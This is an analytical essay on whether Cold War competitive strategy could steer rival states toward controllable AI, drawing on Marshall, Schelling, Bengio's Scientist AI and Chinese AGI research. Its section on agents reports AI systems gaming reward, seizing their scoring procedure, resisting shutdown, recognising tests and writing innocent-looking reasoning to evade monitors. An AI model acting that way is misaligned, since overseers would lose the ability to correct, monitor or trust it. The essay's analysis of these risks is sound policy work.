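# Could States Steer Rivals' AI Investment Toward Safer Approaches Through Competitive Strategy?

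## What it would mean to steer a rival's AI investment

The United States and China are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The race will probably intensify, according to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by specialists in AI and national security. If officials in Washington conclude that they cannot stop China from building advanced AI, they might still be able to influence which kind it builds. A Chinese laboratory with a limited supply of chips could use them for agents that run for days with nobody checking their work, or for systems that its engineers can understand, correct and shut down. That choice matters to other countries because an accident with a system that nobody controls might spread beyond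 the country that built it. Officials in Beijing might likewise be able to influence which kind of AI the United States builds.

American planners asked a similar question about Soviet weapons during the Cold War. Some thought that by choosing its own weapons carefully, the United States could lead the Soviet Union to spend its money on things that threatened Americans less.

### Marshall's long-term competition

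Andrew Marshall, an analyst at RAND, a California research organisation that advised the US Air Force, did much of the early work on this idea. In April 1972 he published a classified RAND report, *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*. Its summary, now public and available in German as RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), begins with Marshall's belief that the United States was in an arms competition that would continue whatever came of the arms talks then under way. He also believed that Washington could not end the competition but could influence its character, partly through treaties and more through its own conduct.

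The rest of the argument depends on each side having a more or less fixed sum to spend in any given period. Marshall thought the United States could probably force the Soviet Union to spend more in certain areas, leaving less money for things more dangerous to Americans. So a planner choosing a weapon had to ask what the other side would buy in response, and what it would then have to do without. *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (Andre, 1990), a review for the Pentagon, describes this as a change in the order of questions: planners should settle on a strategy for an area of the competition before they decide whether to buy a particular weapon for it.

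Marshall was arguing against the view that each side's arms decisions were closely tied to the other's. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, said in 1967 that a nuclear build-up would "necessarily trigger reactions by the other side", and he hoped that the Soviets would answer restraint with restraint. *Knowing Your Enemy* (Balzer, 2024) reports that the United States stopped at 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 submarine-launched ones, while the Soviets had 1,572 and 815 by 1975. Marshall and his RAND colleague James Schlesinger, an economist who became defense secretary in 1973, believed that Soviet choices owed more to history and bureaucratic habit than to American moves. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and the Soviet air defence service was separate and powerful. The country kept buying air defences even as missiles replaced bombers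 as the main danger. Balzer admires Schlesinger and tells the story in his favour, but the 1972 summary supports Balzer's account of what the two men thought. In it, Marshall dismisses the theory of tightly linked arms decisions as either demonstrably wrong or very doubtful.

If Soviet institutions mostly bought what they already wanted, an American planner could encourage an existing habit much more easily than start a new one. Andre records that the Pentagon's later guidelines advised prompting an opponent to respond in ways that fit his own values and interests, because his response would otherwise be hard to predict. By that rule, a state hoping to steer a rival toward controllable AI would need to find a ministry, company or faction in the rival country that already favored it. The state would also struggle to tell whether its strategy had worked, because the rival might have made the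 same investments anyway.

### Competitive strategy, cost imposition and channeling

A competitive strategy is a long-term peacetime plan that sets one's lasting strengths against a rival's lasting weaknesses and anticipates the rival's responses. When the Pentagon adopted the idea as a formal programme in 1986, Andre writes, planners had to think through at least a move, a response and a counter-response. They planned for a period that began five years ahead and ran for fifteen to twenty years or more. Planning that far ahead is difficult for AI because the technology changes quickly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates only from 2017, and a plan that needs fifteen years to work may target a technology that has since been replaced.

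Cost imposition is narrower. It means taking an action that costs a rival more to respond to than it costs the state taking it. Ekman (2014), in *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition*, places it at the most rewarding end of a spectrum of ways to compete, and counts non-financial hardships as costs. He also found that people in the defence world used the phrase for several different things, including ordinary thrift.

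Channeling means getting a rival to move resources from options one fears to options one fears less, whether or not its total spending changes. Schlesinger used this reasoning in a December 1974 memorandum to President Ford supporting the B-1, a bomber that could fly low enough to trouble Soviet defences. He wrote that the plane would force heavy spending on air defence "which could otherwise be diverted to other more worrisome Soviet programs" (quoted in Balzer). According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Competitive Strategies Concept* (1989), Marshall made the same case for the bomber fleet as a whole. He argued that Soviet anti-aircraft missiles were expensive and threatened the United States less than tanks or ballistic missiles would have.

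Comparing what each side paid can show that the bombers imposed costs, but showing that they channeled Soviet spending requires knowing what the Soviets would have bought if the bombers had never existed.

Marshall's wording is also ambiguous in a way that matters for AI. He recommended looking for areas of American advantage and "the steering of the strategic arms competition into these areas, where possible". The later Pentagon programme, in Andre's description, aimed "to channel the competition into more stable and less threatening areas", or into areas where the Soviets performed badly. With bombers and air defences, the advantageous area happened to be the less dangerous one too, but in AI the two could easily differ. A state that led the world in highly autonomous systems might improve its position by drawing a rival into that field, and the rival, being behind, might take risks it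 would otherwise have avoided.

Channeling differs from the more familiar policies of deterrence, arms control and denial. A state deters a rival by threatening consequences if it does something, usually attack, and need not care how the rival divides its budget. Arms control requires the rival's consent and usually a way to check compliance, whereas a state can try channeling without either. Denial removes an option by withholding or destroying what the rival needs, whereas a state that channels leaves the option open and tries to make another look better.

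One policy can do several of these things. The Heritage Foundation paper recommended using competitive strategies to guide both negotiating positions in arms talks and limits on technology sales to the Soviet bloc. A ban on chip sales to China is formally a policy of denial. But a Chinese laboratory that cannot buy the chips will spend its money on something else, which may be safer or more dangerous, even if US policymakers did not consider that effect.

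### Slower, poorer or safer

Frank Carlucci, defense secretary at the end of the Reagan administration, came close to stating the goal of channeling when he wrote his annual report for fiscal year 1990. Ekman quotes him as writing that the department wanted to get the most from its own resources and "to influence the way the Soviets allocate theirs, to minimize the threat". Carlucci also wrote that the programme was not an attempt to bankrupt the Soviet Union.

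Other people involved wanted more than that. Marshall recalled that Schlesinger had come to RAND with the idea of both outlasting the Soviets and encouraging them toward activities "less threatening or even favorable to the United States", which combines exhausting a rival with redirecting it. Of the six ways Andre lists that the Pentagon hoped to gain leverage, only one is to divert the opponent's resources to less threatening forces. The others include making his existing weapons obsolete, encouraging him to keep forces that are easy to defeat, and making him doubt his own plans. A planner could succeed at all of those without affecting the opponent's most dangerous programme.

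Governments could easily fall into the same confusion with AI, where they might want a rival to be slower, poorer or safer. An invented example shows how far these goals can diverge. A rival has 100 units of compute (the chips and processing time used to train and run AI). It puts 80 into an approach that its engineers cannot reliably control, and 20 into a controllable approach, whose systems people can more reliably understand, limit, correct and shut down.

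| What happens to the rival | Total compute | Hard-to-control approach | Controllable approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| It becomes slower | 70 | 56 | 14 |
| It becomes poorer, but protects its AI budget | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| It becomes safer | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| It becomes safer and gains compute | 120 | 50 | 70 |
| It becomes slower and the policy backfires | 90 | 85 | 5 |

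A government that wanted only to hold its rival back would be pleased with the last row and alarmed by the one above it. A government that wanted a safer rival would have the opposite reactions. The last row is a case of backfire, a response that leaves the rival with more of the capability one wanted it to avoid. The slower rival in the second row does less dangerous work, 56 units against 80, and someone might reasonably settle for that. But it also does less controllable work, and it hasn't been steered, because the way it chooses between the two kinds of work hasn't changed.

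The bomber example is also misleading about what "safer" means for AI. Anti-aircraft missiles worried American planners less because they could do less damage to the United States. An AI system that a rival state can reliably control is less likely to cause an accident that harms everyone, but it may also be a better weapon for that state.

A closer parallel is nuclear command and control, the arrangements a government uses to make sure that its weapons fire only when it orders them to. Ekman, citing the economist Thomas Schelling, mentions this as an area where a state could want its rival to be stronger. Marshall's framework also allowed for this, since the American goals he lists in the 1972 RAND summary include shaping strategic forces to make accidental war and rapid escalation less likely. Whether the bargain is a good one for AI depends on how likely one thinks it is that people will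 lose control of these systems, because anyone who thinks the danger is remote has little reason to help a rival build AI systems that are easier to control.

### Marshall's framework and AI

Marshall's framework has already been applied to AI policy, but to help democracies gain an advantage rather than to steer rivals toward safer AI. Andrew Imbrie, a researcher on technology and foreign policy, opens the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Competitive Strategies for Democracy in the Age of AI* with the 1972 report and Marshall's phrase about an "efficient, effective U.S. competitive role". Ekman had earlier applied the Cold War ideas to China, but to its air force and missiles rather than its AI.

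Researchers who study technology races tend to treat safety as a matter of pace. In RAND's mathematical model of the AGI race, each state decides whether to accelerate by weighing the benefit of being first against the risks it perceives. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned to reduce its dangers. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, a survey for philanthropists, outlines remedies that include non-proliferation measures and better threat assessment. No one seems to have published a proposal to use competitive strategy to move a rival state toward more controllable AI, or a study testing whether it would work.

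Anyone making such a proposal would have to account for some large differences from the Soviet case. Balzer points out that the Soviet Union was cut off from the world economy and had a comparatively weak defence industry, and that neither is true of China. Marshall's reasoning also depends on the rival having a limited budget. Schlesinger mocked American analysts for treating Soviet resources as if they arrived "like manna", but a large AI company can sometimes raise more money to cover a new expense, so spending on one approach need not reduce spending on another. The company may be limited instead by chips, experienced engineers or time. Air defence missiles and ballistic missiles were also largely separate purchases, while two approaches to AI can share staff, data and hardware, so progress on the controllable one may speed up the other.

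### What kinds of evidence there are

Nobody has tested the proposal directly, so the evidence for and against it comes from several neighbouring fields. Economic theory can predict which way a buyer will tend to move when one option becomes more expensive, provided the buyer responds to costs. That condition has long been disputed. Shishko (1979), in *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future*, described two schools among those who studied the subject, one borrowing from business planning and the other from economics. Marshall, who was interested in bureaucratic habit, would have doubted that a defence ministry responds to costs as a sensible consumer would.

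Formal models of technology races show what follows from stated assumptions about the rivals. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard (the state behind in the race) cuts corners if it is highly hostile to the leader and close behind it, and holds back if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. A modeller can therefore show that the degree of hostility matters a great deal, but needs other evidence to find out how hostile a real government is. Marshall recommended war games in 1972 because they make planners face the constraints on both sides and the way one move leads to another. War games are good for finding responses that nobody had considered, but much weaker as forecasts, because the people playing the rival are usually not its actual decision-makers.

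Historical cases involve actual government spending, but Ekman complains that writers mostly collect the successes, count the costs incompletely, and leave it unclear whether anyone planned the result or only noticed it afterwards. Statistical studies of arms races avoid hand-picking cases by covering many pairs of states over many years. They can show whether one country's military spending tends to follow another's, but total budgets reveal little about what the money bought, which is what channeling is about.

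Restrictions on chip sales to China provide evidence about AI itself. The United States adopted them to hold China back, so any shift they have caused between more and less controllable approaches is a side effect. Researchers have to separate that shift from everything else that changed in the industry over the same few years.

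## Which approaches to AI are more controllable, and who chooses between them

A state that hoped to steer a rival's AI investment would first have to decide which kinds of AI it wanted the rival to build. Researchers have proposed several that they think people could control more easily than the systems the leading companies now sell, but they disagree about how much capability each would sacrifice. The proposals overlap, and a laboratory can combine two or three of them in one product, so a rival will usually be choosing how much to rely on each.

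### Agents, and reasoning that people can read

The leading companies are building general agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and use tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Developers first train a large neural network to predict human text. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards the successful attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to them. The resulting systems can do useful work unattended, but the developers choose only what to reward and cannot be sure what goals the system learns.

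Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks this recipe is dangerous. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that a scoring procedure can reward behaviour that follows an instruction literally without serving its purpose. Even with perfect scoring, a system may learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it later. A very capable system might also earn the most reward by taking control of the scoring procedure, which would give it a reason to stop people from switching it off. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others) and affordances (the range of actions open to a system). In their view, dangerous agency needs all three, so a designer can make a system safer by limiting any one of them.

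Companies that build agents give up no capability, and they expect to correct bad behaviour through further training and monitoring. In an April 2026 interview with *80,000 Hours* podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio called this a game of cat and mouse, because current models can often tell when someone is testing them.

An agent is easier to monitor if it reasons in words. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a person or a second model can read those steps and intervene if they reveal a plan to cheat. A developer could instead let the model reason in long lists of numbers that are never turned into text. Such a list can hold far more information than a single word, so a developer who requires readable steps may give up some speed and ability. The main objection to relying on written steps is that they may not match the computation that produces the answer. If developers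 penalise suspicious-looking text, the model may just learn to write text that looks innocent.

Of these approaches, readable reasoning requires the smallest change, since a company could adopt it without giving up agents, but the company could also drop it in its next model. Some Chinese laboratories may move away from it for reasons unrelated to safety. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes their interest in world models, which plan by simulating the physical results of an action, whereas today's reasoning models search through steps expressed in language. Engineers would probably find a simulated sequence of physical states harder to check than text.

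### Narrow systems

A developer can also build a system that does one job, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or spotting faults in a power grid. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting what information a system has, what it can do and how far ahead it can plan. A system that has no information about people or computers has little means of deceiving people or breaking into computers. Narrow systems are less flexible, however. A company that sells ten of them has to build and maintain ten products, and none of them can take on a task that nobody foresaw.

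Narrow systems can still do a lot of damage when people use them as intended. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, report that Ukrainian forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly fourteen times less powerful than an Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip. They also describe Zhousidun, a data set of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A planner who persuaded a rival to move from general agents to narrow systems could face more systems like these.

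### Predictors and formal guarantees

Bengio and his co-authors would go further and remove goal-directedness altogether. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and gives each one a probability. An inference machine uses all the theories to estimate the probability that a possible answer to a question is true. The system treats human writing as evidence of what somebody claimed. If the training data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", the system learns that a person wrote it and has to estimate separately whether it is true.

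The first use they have in mind is as a guardrail that checks actions proposed by another AI. As an invented example, suppose one theory has a 70% probability and implies that a proposed action has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, while a competing theory has a 30% probability and implies a 40% chance. The combined estimate of the risk is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.40, or 12.7%. If the operator tolerates no more than 5%, the guardrail blocks the action, even though it would have allowed it based on the more probable theory alone.

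A pure predictor cannot act, and Wiblin objected that people want agents. Bengio answers that an agent can be built from a predictor. Software would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and then choose accordingly. He believes the same kind of mathematics can show that such an agent is safe. But the 2025 paper lists a very similar procedure among the hazards, in which a user keeps asking the predictor what an agent would do next and has ordinary software carry out the answers. Such a user could leave out the safety goal.

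Other researchers want to show mathematically, before anyone switches a system on, that it will stay within stated limits. In the most ambitious version, engineers write a model of the world and a precise definition of harm, and a program then checks a proof that the AI will rarely cause harm. Such a system could take on only tasks for which somebody can supply the model and the definition, which might be feasible for a chemical plant but hopeless for a diplomatic negotiation. Bengio and his co-authors themselves doubt that anyone can formally separate right from wrong behaviour without listing every case.

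*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) offers a more limited guarantee. It summarises a paper by Bengio's team at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build Scientist AI. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to understate danger in a coordinated way across many separate answers. Training never rewards the system for the real-world consequences of its answers, so nothing in training pushes its errors to line up. The team proves that, under stated assumptions, a dangerous predictor is very unlikely to result, much as a fair coin is very unlikely to land heads fifty times in a row. The assumptions could fail if one habit absorbed from human writing biased all the answers at once. LawZero proposes experiments to test them, and says the proof does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents that someone builds on top of the predictor.

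LawZero concludes that there is no tradeoff between accuracy and safety. This may well be right about accuracy, but companies also sell AI that carries out tasks, and many customers would choose a slightly less accurate system that completes tasks over a perfectly accurate one that only makes predictions.

### Are China's alternatives safer?

Some Chinese institutes already look for routes to AGI other than ever-larger language models, and an American planner might hope to encourage them. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected doubts about language models from senior Chinese scientists. They also searched the technical literature and found 78 papers, of which they discarded 15 as off topic and singled out 24 that tackle problems standing between large models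 and general intelligence. Their search shows that the alternative research exists and that well-known scientists take part in it, but 24 hand-picked papers cannot show how much money it receives. A later report, *Wuhan’s AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), says that large models still account for a significant part of China's AI investment.

The clearest departure is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which opened in 2020 with state backing. According to CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, it is the only Chinese laboratory that openly makes AGI its sole mission. Its director, Zhu Songchun, has compared building bigger language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He wants an AI that learns from little data by exploring an environment, guided by built-in values.

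Zhu presents this as a solution to AGI safety, and it might help, because engineers may find an explicit set of values easier to inspect than the billions of numbers inside a language model. By Bengio's account of agency, though, BIGAI is moving in a less safe direction. According to Hannas and colleagues, Zhu's requirements for a general AI include handling unlimited tasks and generating tasks of its own. The abstract of his 2025 ICLR talk, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, introduces TongTong, a simulated little girl "driven by her own value system with desires and goals". On the institute's own test, she performs like a child of three or four. Her limited ability makes her harmless for now, but it doesn't show whether people could control a much more capable successor.

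Many more Chinese institutions are working on embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world or a simulation of it. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as a type of agentic AI, and a robot has more ways to affect the world than a chatbot. Embodied AI may also develop more slowly. Qian thinks a cycle of self-improvement involving robots and factories would take much longer than one in which software rewrites software. That would give other countries more time to react, although the resulting system might be no easier to control.

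Chinese officials want AI that they can control, but they mean something different by control. Hannas and his colleagues think that Beijing probably supports alternatives to large language models partly because those models are unpredictable and hard to censor, and they note that the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. The values in Zhu's approach would be the Party's. The Wuhan report describes a plan for "autonomously controllable AGI", and Chinese officials commonly use "autonomously controllable" to describe technology that no foreign supplier can cut off. An AI could be politically acceptable and independent of foreign suppliers but still resist correction by its own engineers.

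A smaller Chinese effort may come closest to what an outside planner would want. In January 2025 China's main science funding agency issued guidelines for a research programme on explainable AI, and one of the institutes behind Wuhan's large models says it aims for "interpretable" and "trustworthy" systems. The goals are mixed, though, since the same guidelines also call for agents that learn on their own in complex physical environments.

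### Four conditions for steering

Suppose that a state settled on one of these options anyway and tried to draw a rival toward it. Four things would have to be true:

- The safer option is nearly as competitive as the one it would replace.
- Outsiders can see which option the rival has chosen.
- Someone on the rival's side can redirect the money.
- The choice lasts long enough to matter.

Nobody has yet shown at full scale that a safer approach is competitive. Bengio thinks Scientist AI need not cost more than current systems and might be more capable. When Wiblin asked why companies were not investing in it, Bengio answered that they had not yet seen the mathematics and that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to existing methods. Both explanations may be true, but the companies may also have judged correctly that it would not be profitable. LawZero had raised about $35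 million at the time, and a frontier-scale model would need billions. Scientist AI becomes safer as its developer adds compute, because its answers come closer to the correct probabilities. Keeping chips from a rival would therefore make any Scientist AI the rival built less capable and less safe.

A state that makes the leading approach more expensive for its rival could lead the rival to switch to a worse one. Wiblin suggested that a trailing company might bet on an unusual approach because success could carry it past the leaders, and Bengio found this plausible. Qian describes a similar incentive in China, where researchers are short of compute but have a huge manufacturing base, and so have reason to favour theories of AGI in which robots matter more than chips. Chinese laboratories have in fact turned to embodied AI, though this does not free them from the shortage entirely. *Embodied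 AI*, a study by the German institute MERICS, finds that China's humanoid robot makers depend on Nvidia's chips and software.

An analyst in Washington can count China's robot centres and read its action plans, but learns little from them about how a Chinese laboratory trains its models. Qian gives two examples of work that American companies would recognise as a step toward AI that improves itself. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that feeds records of its agents' work back into training, and said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither used the usual term for self-improvement, and Chinese observers generally regard MiniMax as a purely commercial firm. Chinese analysts have a similar difficulty with American companies,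 which do not release everything they build.

Even a detailed inspection might not show whether a system is a predictor or an agent, because the difference can lie in a short piece of software wrapped around the same neural network. Military use is equally hard to detect. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the Perry World House collection that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so checking compliance with an agreement would mean intruding on a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware. A planner trying to steer a rival without its consent would have to rely on intelligence gathering instead.

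In the United States, the executives and investors of a few companies control most AI investment. The federal government can influence them with contracts, research grants and regulation, but it does not set their research budgets. A foreign government that wanted to change American AI would have to change what looks profitable to those companies. Bengio describes firms as absorbed in short-term survival, which suggests that they would respond much faster to a competitor's success than to an argument about safety.

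Accounts differ on how much the Chinese state directs AI development. Hannas and his colleagues call it "state-driven". Qian describes the pursuit of AGI as a bottom-up movement in which scientists present their own plans in the language of official policy. The Wire China reports that the top leaders have yet to make AGI a national priority, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that private companies are central to the national strategy and that local governments are encouraged to experiment. These accounts are partly about different sources of funding. Ministries and cities can redirect what they give to BIGAI, the robot centres and university laboratories, but they have less say over how a company such as DeepSeek or MiniMax divides its compute from week to week.

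Chinese scientists may be the people to influence. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks that AGI requires machines able to act in the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi Jinping. China's five-year plan of March 2026 encourages the exploration of paths to AGI and lists multimodal, agentic, embodied and swarm AI. Qian says this wording closely follows how Chinese scientists had already described the field. She cannot show that they caused it, but the timing fits. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, says in a 2026 interview (Geopolitechs, *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*) that companies avoid paying for trial and error, but follow with much more money once someone has proved a path. If he is right, a working demonstration of a controllable system would change Chinese investment more than pressure on Beijing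 would.

Huang's case also shows that such choices can change quickly. The January 2025 CSET report quotes him naming three paths to general AI: large models built on big data, embodied models and brain emulation. In the 2026 interview he says his institute has settled on predicting the next token (a word or other small unit of data) as the only universal path, and that this works for images, video and robot actions as well as text. He adds that "understanding the principles is not necessary" before building such systems, a view that fits badly with controllable AI. A planner who had counted him as a supporter of alternatives would have been wrong within about a year.

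The approaches that a rival could adopt most easily are also the easiest to abandon. Scientist AI can reuse almost all the techniques and data behind current models, which makes it easier to switch to it and to switch back. Commitments to buildings, factories and degree courses last longer. Under its plan for 2025 to 2027, Beijing aims to deploy some 10,000 embodied robots and build an industry worth 100 billion yuan (about $13.8 billion). Hannas and colleagues report that eight leading universities plan to offer a degree in embodied intelligence. China will probably stay with embodied AI for years, but nobody has shown that embodied AI is safer.

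### Control makes a better weapon

Even a state that met all four conditions might regret steering a rival toward more controllable AI. Military commanders have good reason to distrust an agent that may ignore orders, misread its goal or behave differently in the field than it did in tests. A rival that solved those problems could put AI into weapons and command systems where it would not otherwise have used it.

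Readable reasoning would help a general and a civilian regulator in roughly the same way. A good predictor is useful to anyone making plans. Bengio and his co-authors warn that people could use Scientist AI to design biological weapons or write propaganda that sways elections, and they propose using a second copy of the system to block such requests. But in a state programme, the government would decide which requests to block, and it could exempt its own armed forces. Research on embodied AI already has military connections. Two of the twelve Chinese institutions with the most papers on the subject belong to the "Seven Sons", a group of universities with ties to the Chinese military.

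Bengio now worries more about what people will do with AI that obeys them than about accidentally losing control of it. He told Wiblin that a small group using AI to seize lasting power was probably the more likely catastrophe, partly because he now sees a way to prevent loss of control. He proposes a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, refrain from using it to dominate one another and share the benefits. Rivals would have to agree to such a treaty, whereas channeling is meant to work without their agreement.

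## How a cost changes what a rival buys

A state that wants to steer a rival without its consent has to influence the rival's own choices, usually by making one of them more expensive. *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (Schelling, 1967) is an analysis of how the rival might respond. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, published it five years before Marshall's RAND report. He began by defending a common rule in defence analysis, that a country choosing its weapons should weigh its own costs against the costs to its enemy. The economist Frederic Scherer had said that he could not see the logic of this rule. Schelling set out to explain it to him and found that he had also missed an important part of it.

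### When an enemy's cost is a gain

The rule works in a zero-sum contest, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses. Even there, a cost is only shorthand for the enemy's losses elsewhere. Schelling imagines two enemies fighting a dozen separate contests at once, with resources they can move between them. An analyst who studies only one contest cannot see the other eleven. But if the enemy brings in extra troops to win it, those troops must have come from the others, and their cost is a rough measure of how much weaker the enemy has become there. It can therefore make sense to do something that the enemy will completely defeat, provided that the enemy must divert many resources to defeat it.

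People asked Schelling whether he would buy a hundred-dollar vest to protect himself from a five-cent bullet. He said anyone who values his life would. The useful question was whether the enemy should have bought the bullet, and the answer was yes if the vest was expensive enough.

The shorthand fails once the two sides share any interest. Scherer thought it would hold if the enemy's military budget were fixed, but Schelling considered that condition far too weak. Two countries with fixed budgets may both want to avoid an accidental war, so a cost that makes one of them more accident-prone hurts both. Some costs also fall on people outside the contest. If a fuel shortage leaves the enemy's civilians cold but its army fully supplied, an analyst could record a large cost to the enemy even though his own side gained nothing.

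In his first model, Schelling assumes a fixed budget, as Marshall later did. Marshall's plan depended on the rival spending more on whatever became expensive, but the rival may instead buy much less of it and spend the savings on whatever the other side fears most.

### Missiles and launch sites

In the model, a rival divides its budget between missiles and the sites that hold them. If it crowds its missiles onto a few sites, it can afford more missiles, but an attacker can destroy them more easily. Schelling distinguishes the rival's first-strike force, the missiles it could launch in a surprise attack, from its second-strike force, those that would survive an attack on it. If the United States mainly wants to prevent a war, it would rather the rival spend on sites. A rival that mainly wants to deter an attack would partly share that preference.

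Suppose the rival has a budget of K, measured in units of the price of one missile. It buys X missiles and Y sites, and each site costs a times as much as a missile, so X = K − aY. The United States has M attacking missiles and aims the same number, M/Y, at each site. A site has a probability P of surviving any one of them, so its chance of surviving them all is P^(M/Y). The number of missiles the rival can expect to have left is:

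(K − aY) × P^(M/Y)

The rival chooses Y to make this number as large as possible. Adding sites improves each missile's chance of survival but leaves less money for missiles. The rival has found the best balance when moving a little more money to sites would raise the survival rate by the same percentage as it reduced the number of missiles. If S is the amount spent on sites (a × Y), that condition becomes:

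S² / (K − S) = a × M × ln(1/P)

The left side grows with S. When the price of sites rises, the right side grows, so S must rise too. The rival therefore spends more on sites and buys fewer missiles, whatever its budget and the original prices.

Schelling gave no numbers for this model. The table uses a budget of 100, an attacking force of 50 and a 50% chance that a site survives each attacking missile.

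| Prices | Sites | Spent on sites | Missiles | Missiles expected to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A site and a missile each cost 1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 56.0 | 25.5 |
| The price of a site doubles | 27.8 | 55.5 | 44.5 | 12.8 |
| The price of a missile doubles | 44.0 | 44.0 | 28.0 | 12.7 |

When sites double in price, the rival spends 55.5 on them instead of 44, and its spending on missiles falls from 56 to 44.5, even though missiles have become the better bargain. Economists explain such results by separating two effects of a price rise. The substitution effect is the buyer's move toward the alternatives, and the income effect comes from the buyer having less left to spend on everything.

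We can measure both effects in this case. If the rival received about 39 extra units of money, just enough to restore the 25.5 surviving missiles it had before, it would buy about 69 missiles at the new prices. The substitution effect is the increase of 13 over what it had at first. Without the extra money it buys only 44.5, so the income effect removes about 25. The income effect is larger, so the first-strike force shrinks.

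The bottom row shows what happens if missiles become more expensive instead. The rival can expect almost the same number of survivors, so if it cared only about retaliation, it would hardly mind which price went up. The United States would much prefer that missiles become more expensive, because it would then face 28 of them rather than 44.5. Schelling reached the same preference without arithmetic. He argued that if the total cost to the rival is about equal, it is better to raise the price of missiles, because the rival will shift toward whichever item has become relatively cheaper.

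Schelling also warned that a minor change to the model could reverse the result for sites. For example, the rival might value missiles for their own sake, perhaps because it might want to strike first. If it values each missile it owns at a fifth of a surviving one, doubling the price of sites still reduces its missiles, from about 62 to 56. If it values each one at half a surviving missile, the same doubling increases its missiles from about 69 to 98, and it keeps them all on a single site because spreading them out has become too expensive. An American planner facing such a rival should hope that sites stay cheap, and Schelling thought he should avoid threatening the sites at all if he could.

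A ministry that budgets by habit, as Marshall thought the Soviet one did, would not follow these equations, but some habits can make channeling work better than the model predicts. A rival that insisted on having 44 sites at any price would spend 88 units on them after the price doubled, and could afford only 12 missiles. If its armed services instead always split the budget in the same proportions, it would still buy 56 missiles but build half as many sites. An American planner would have to know which habit the ministry had, and might not be able to tell from its past budgets if prices had never changed much.

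### Four cents a missile

In Schelling's second numerical case, the rival wants 50 missiles to survive an attack. It is about to buy 100 partly protected missiles at $1 each, half of which the United States could destroy. Fully protected missiles cost $2.20 each, so 50 of them would cost $110, and the rival prefers to spend $100 on the partly protected ones.

The United States then develops a device that lets it destroy 75% of the partly protected missiles. The rival would now need 200 of them, costing $200, for 50 to survive, so it buys 50 fully protected missiles for $110 instead. That is only $10 more than it planned to spend, a poor return for the United States if the device was expensive. But the rival now has 50 missiles to use in a surprise attack instead of 100, and Schelling thought this could be worth far more than the $10. The United States would have got the same reduction if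 the fully protected missiles had cost $2.01 each, which would have added 50 cents to the rival's spending, or $3.99 each, which would have added $99.50.

Schelling then adds another option, an unprotected missile. The United States could already destroy 75% of these, and the new device doesn't change that, so the rival would need 200 for 50 to survive. The table shows what it would cost to have 50 missiles of each kind survive.

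| Kind of missile | Price of one | Number needed before the device | Cost | Number needed after the device | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly protected | $1.00 | 100 | $100 | 200 | $200 |
| Fully protected | $2.20 | 50 | $110 | 50 | $110 |
| Unprotected, if slightly cheaper | $0.53 | 200 | $106 | 200 | $106 |
| Unprotected, if slightly dearer | $0.57 | 200 | $114 | 200 | $114 |

If unprotected missiles cost 57 cents, the rival buys 50 fully protected ones, and its first-strike force halves. If they cost 53 cents, it buys 200 unprotected ones, and the force doubles. Schelling wrote that for the rival "the decision is marginal; to us it is systemic." The American device is the same in both cases, and the rival's extra costs, $6 and $10, are nearly the same.

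Schelling concluded that a planner can infer little about his own gain from the size of a rival's cost, and may not even be able to tell whether he has gained or lost. Applying a standard discount to the rival's costs does not fix this, so the planner has to work out what the rival will buy.

This is a problem for anyone who ranks strategies by the costs they impose, as Ekman does on his spectrum. He acknowledges that cost imposition depends on predicting the rival's response correctly, but in Schelling's example the prediction would have to be accurate to within four cents a missile.

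To change what the rival buys, the United States would also have to let it find out about the American device early enough to change its orders. If the device stayed secret, the rival would keep all 100 of its original missiles, and the United States would benefit only if the United States attacked. In a zero-sum contest, by contrast, a country always prefers that its enemy fail to adapt.

### Capabilities that one wants a rival to have

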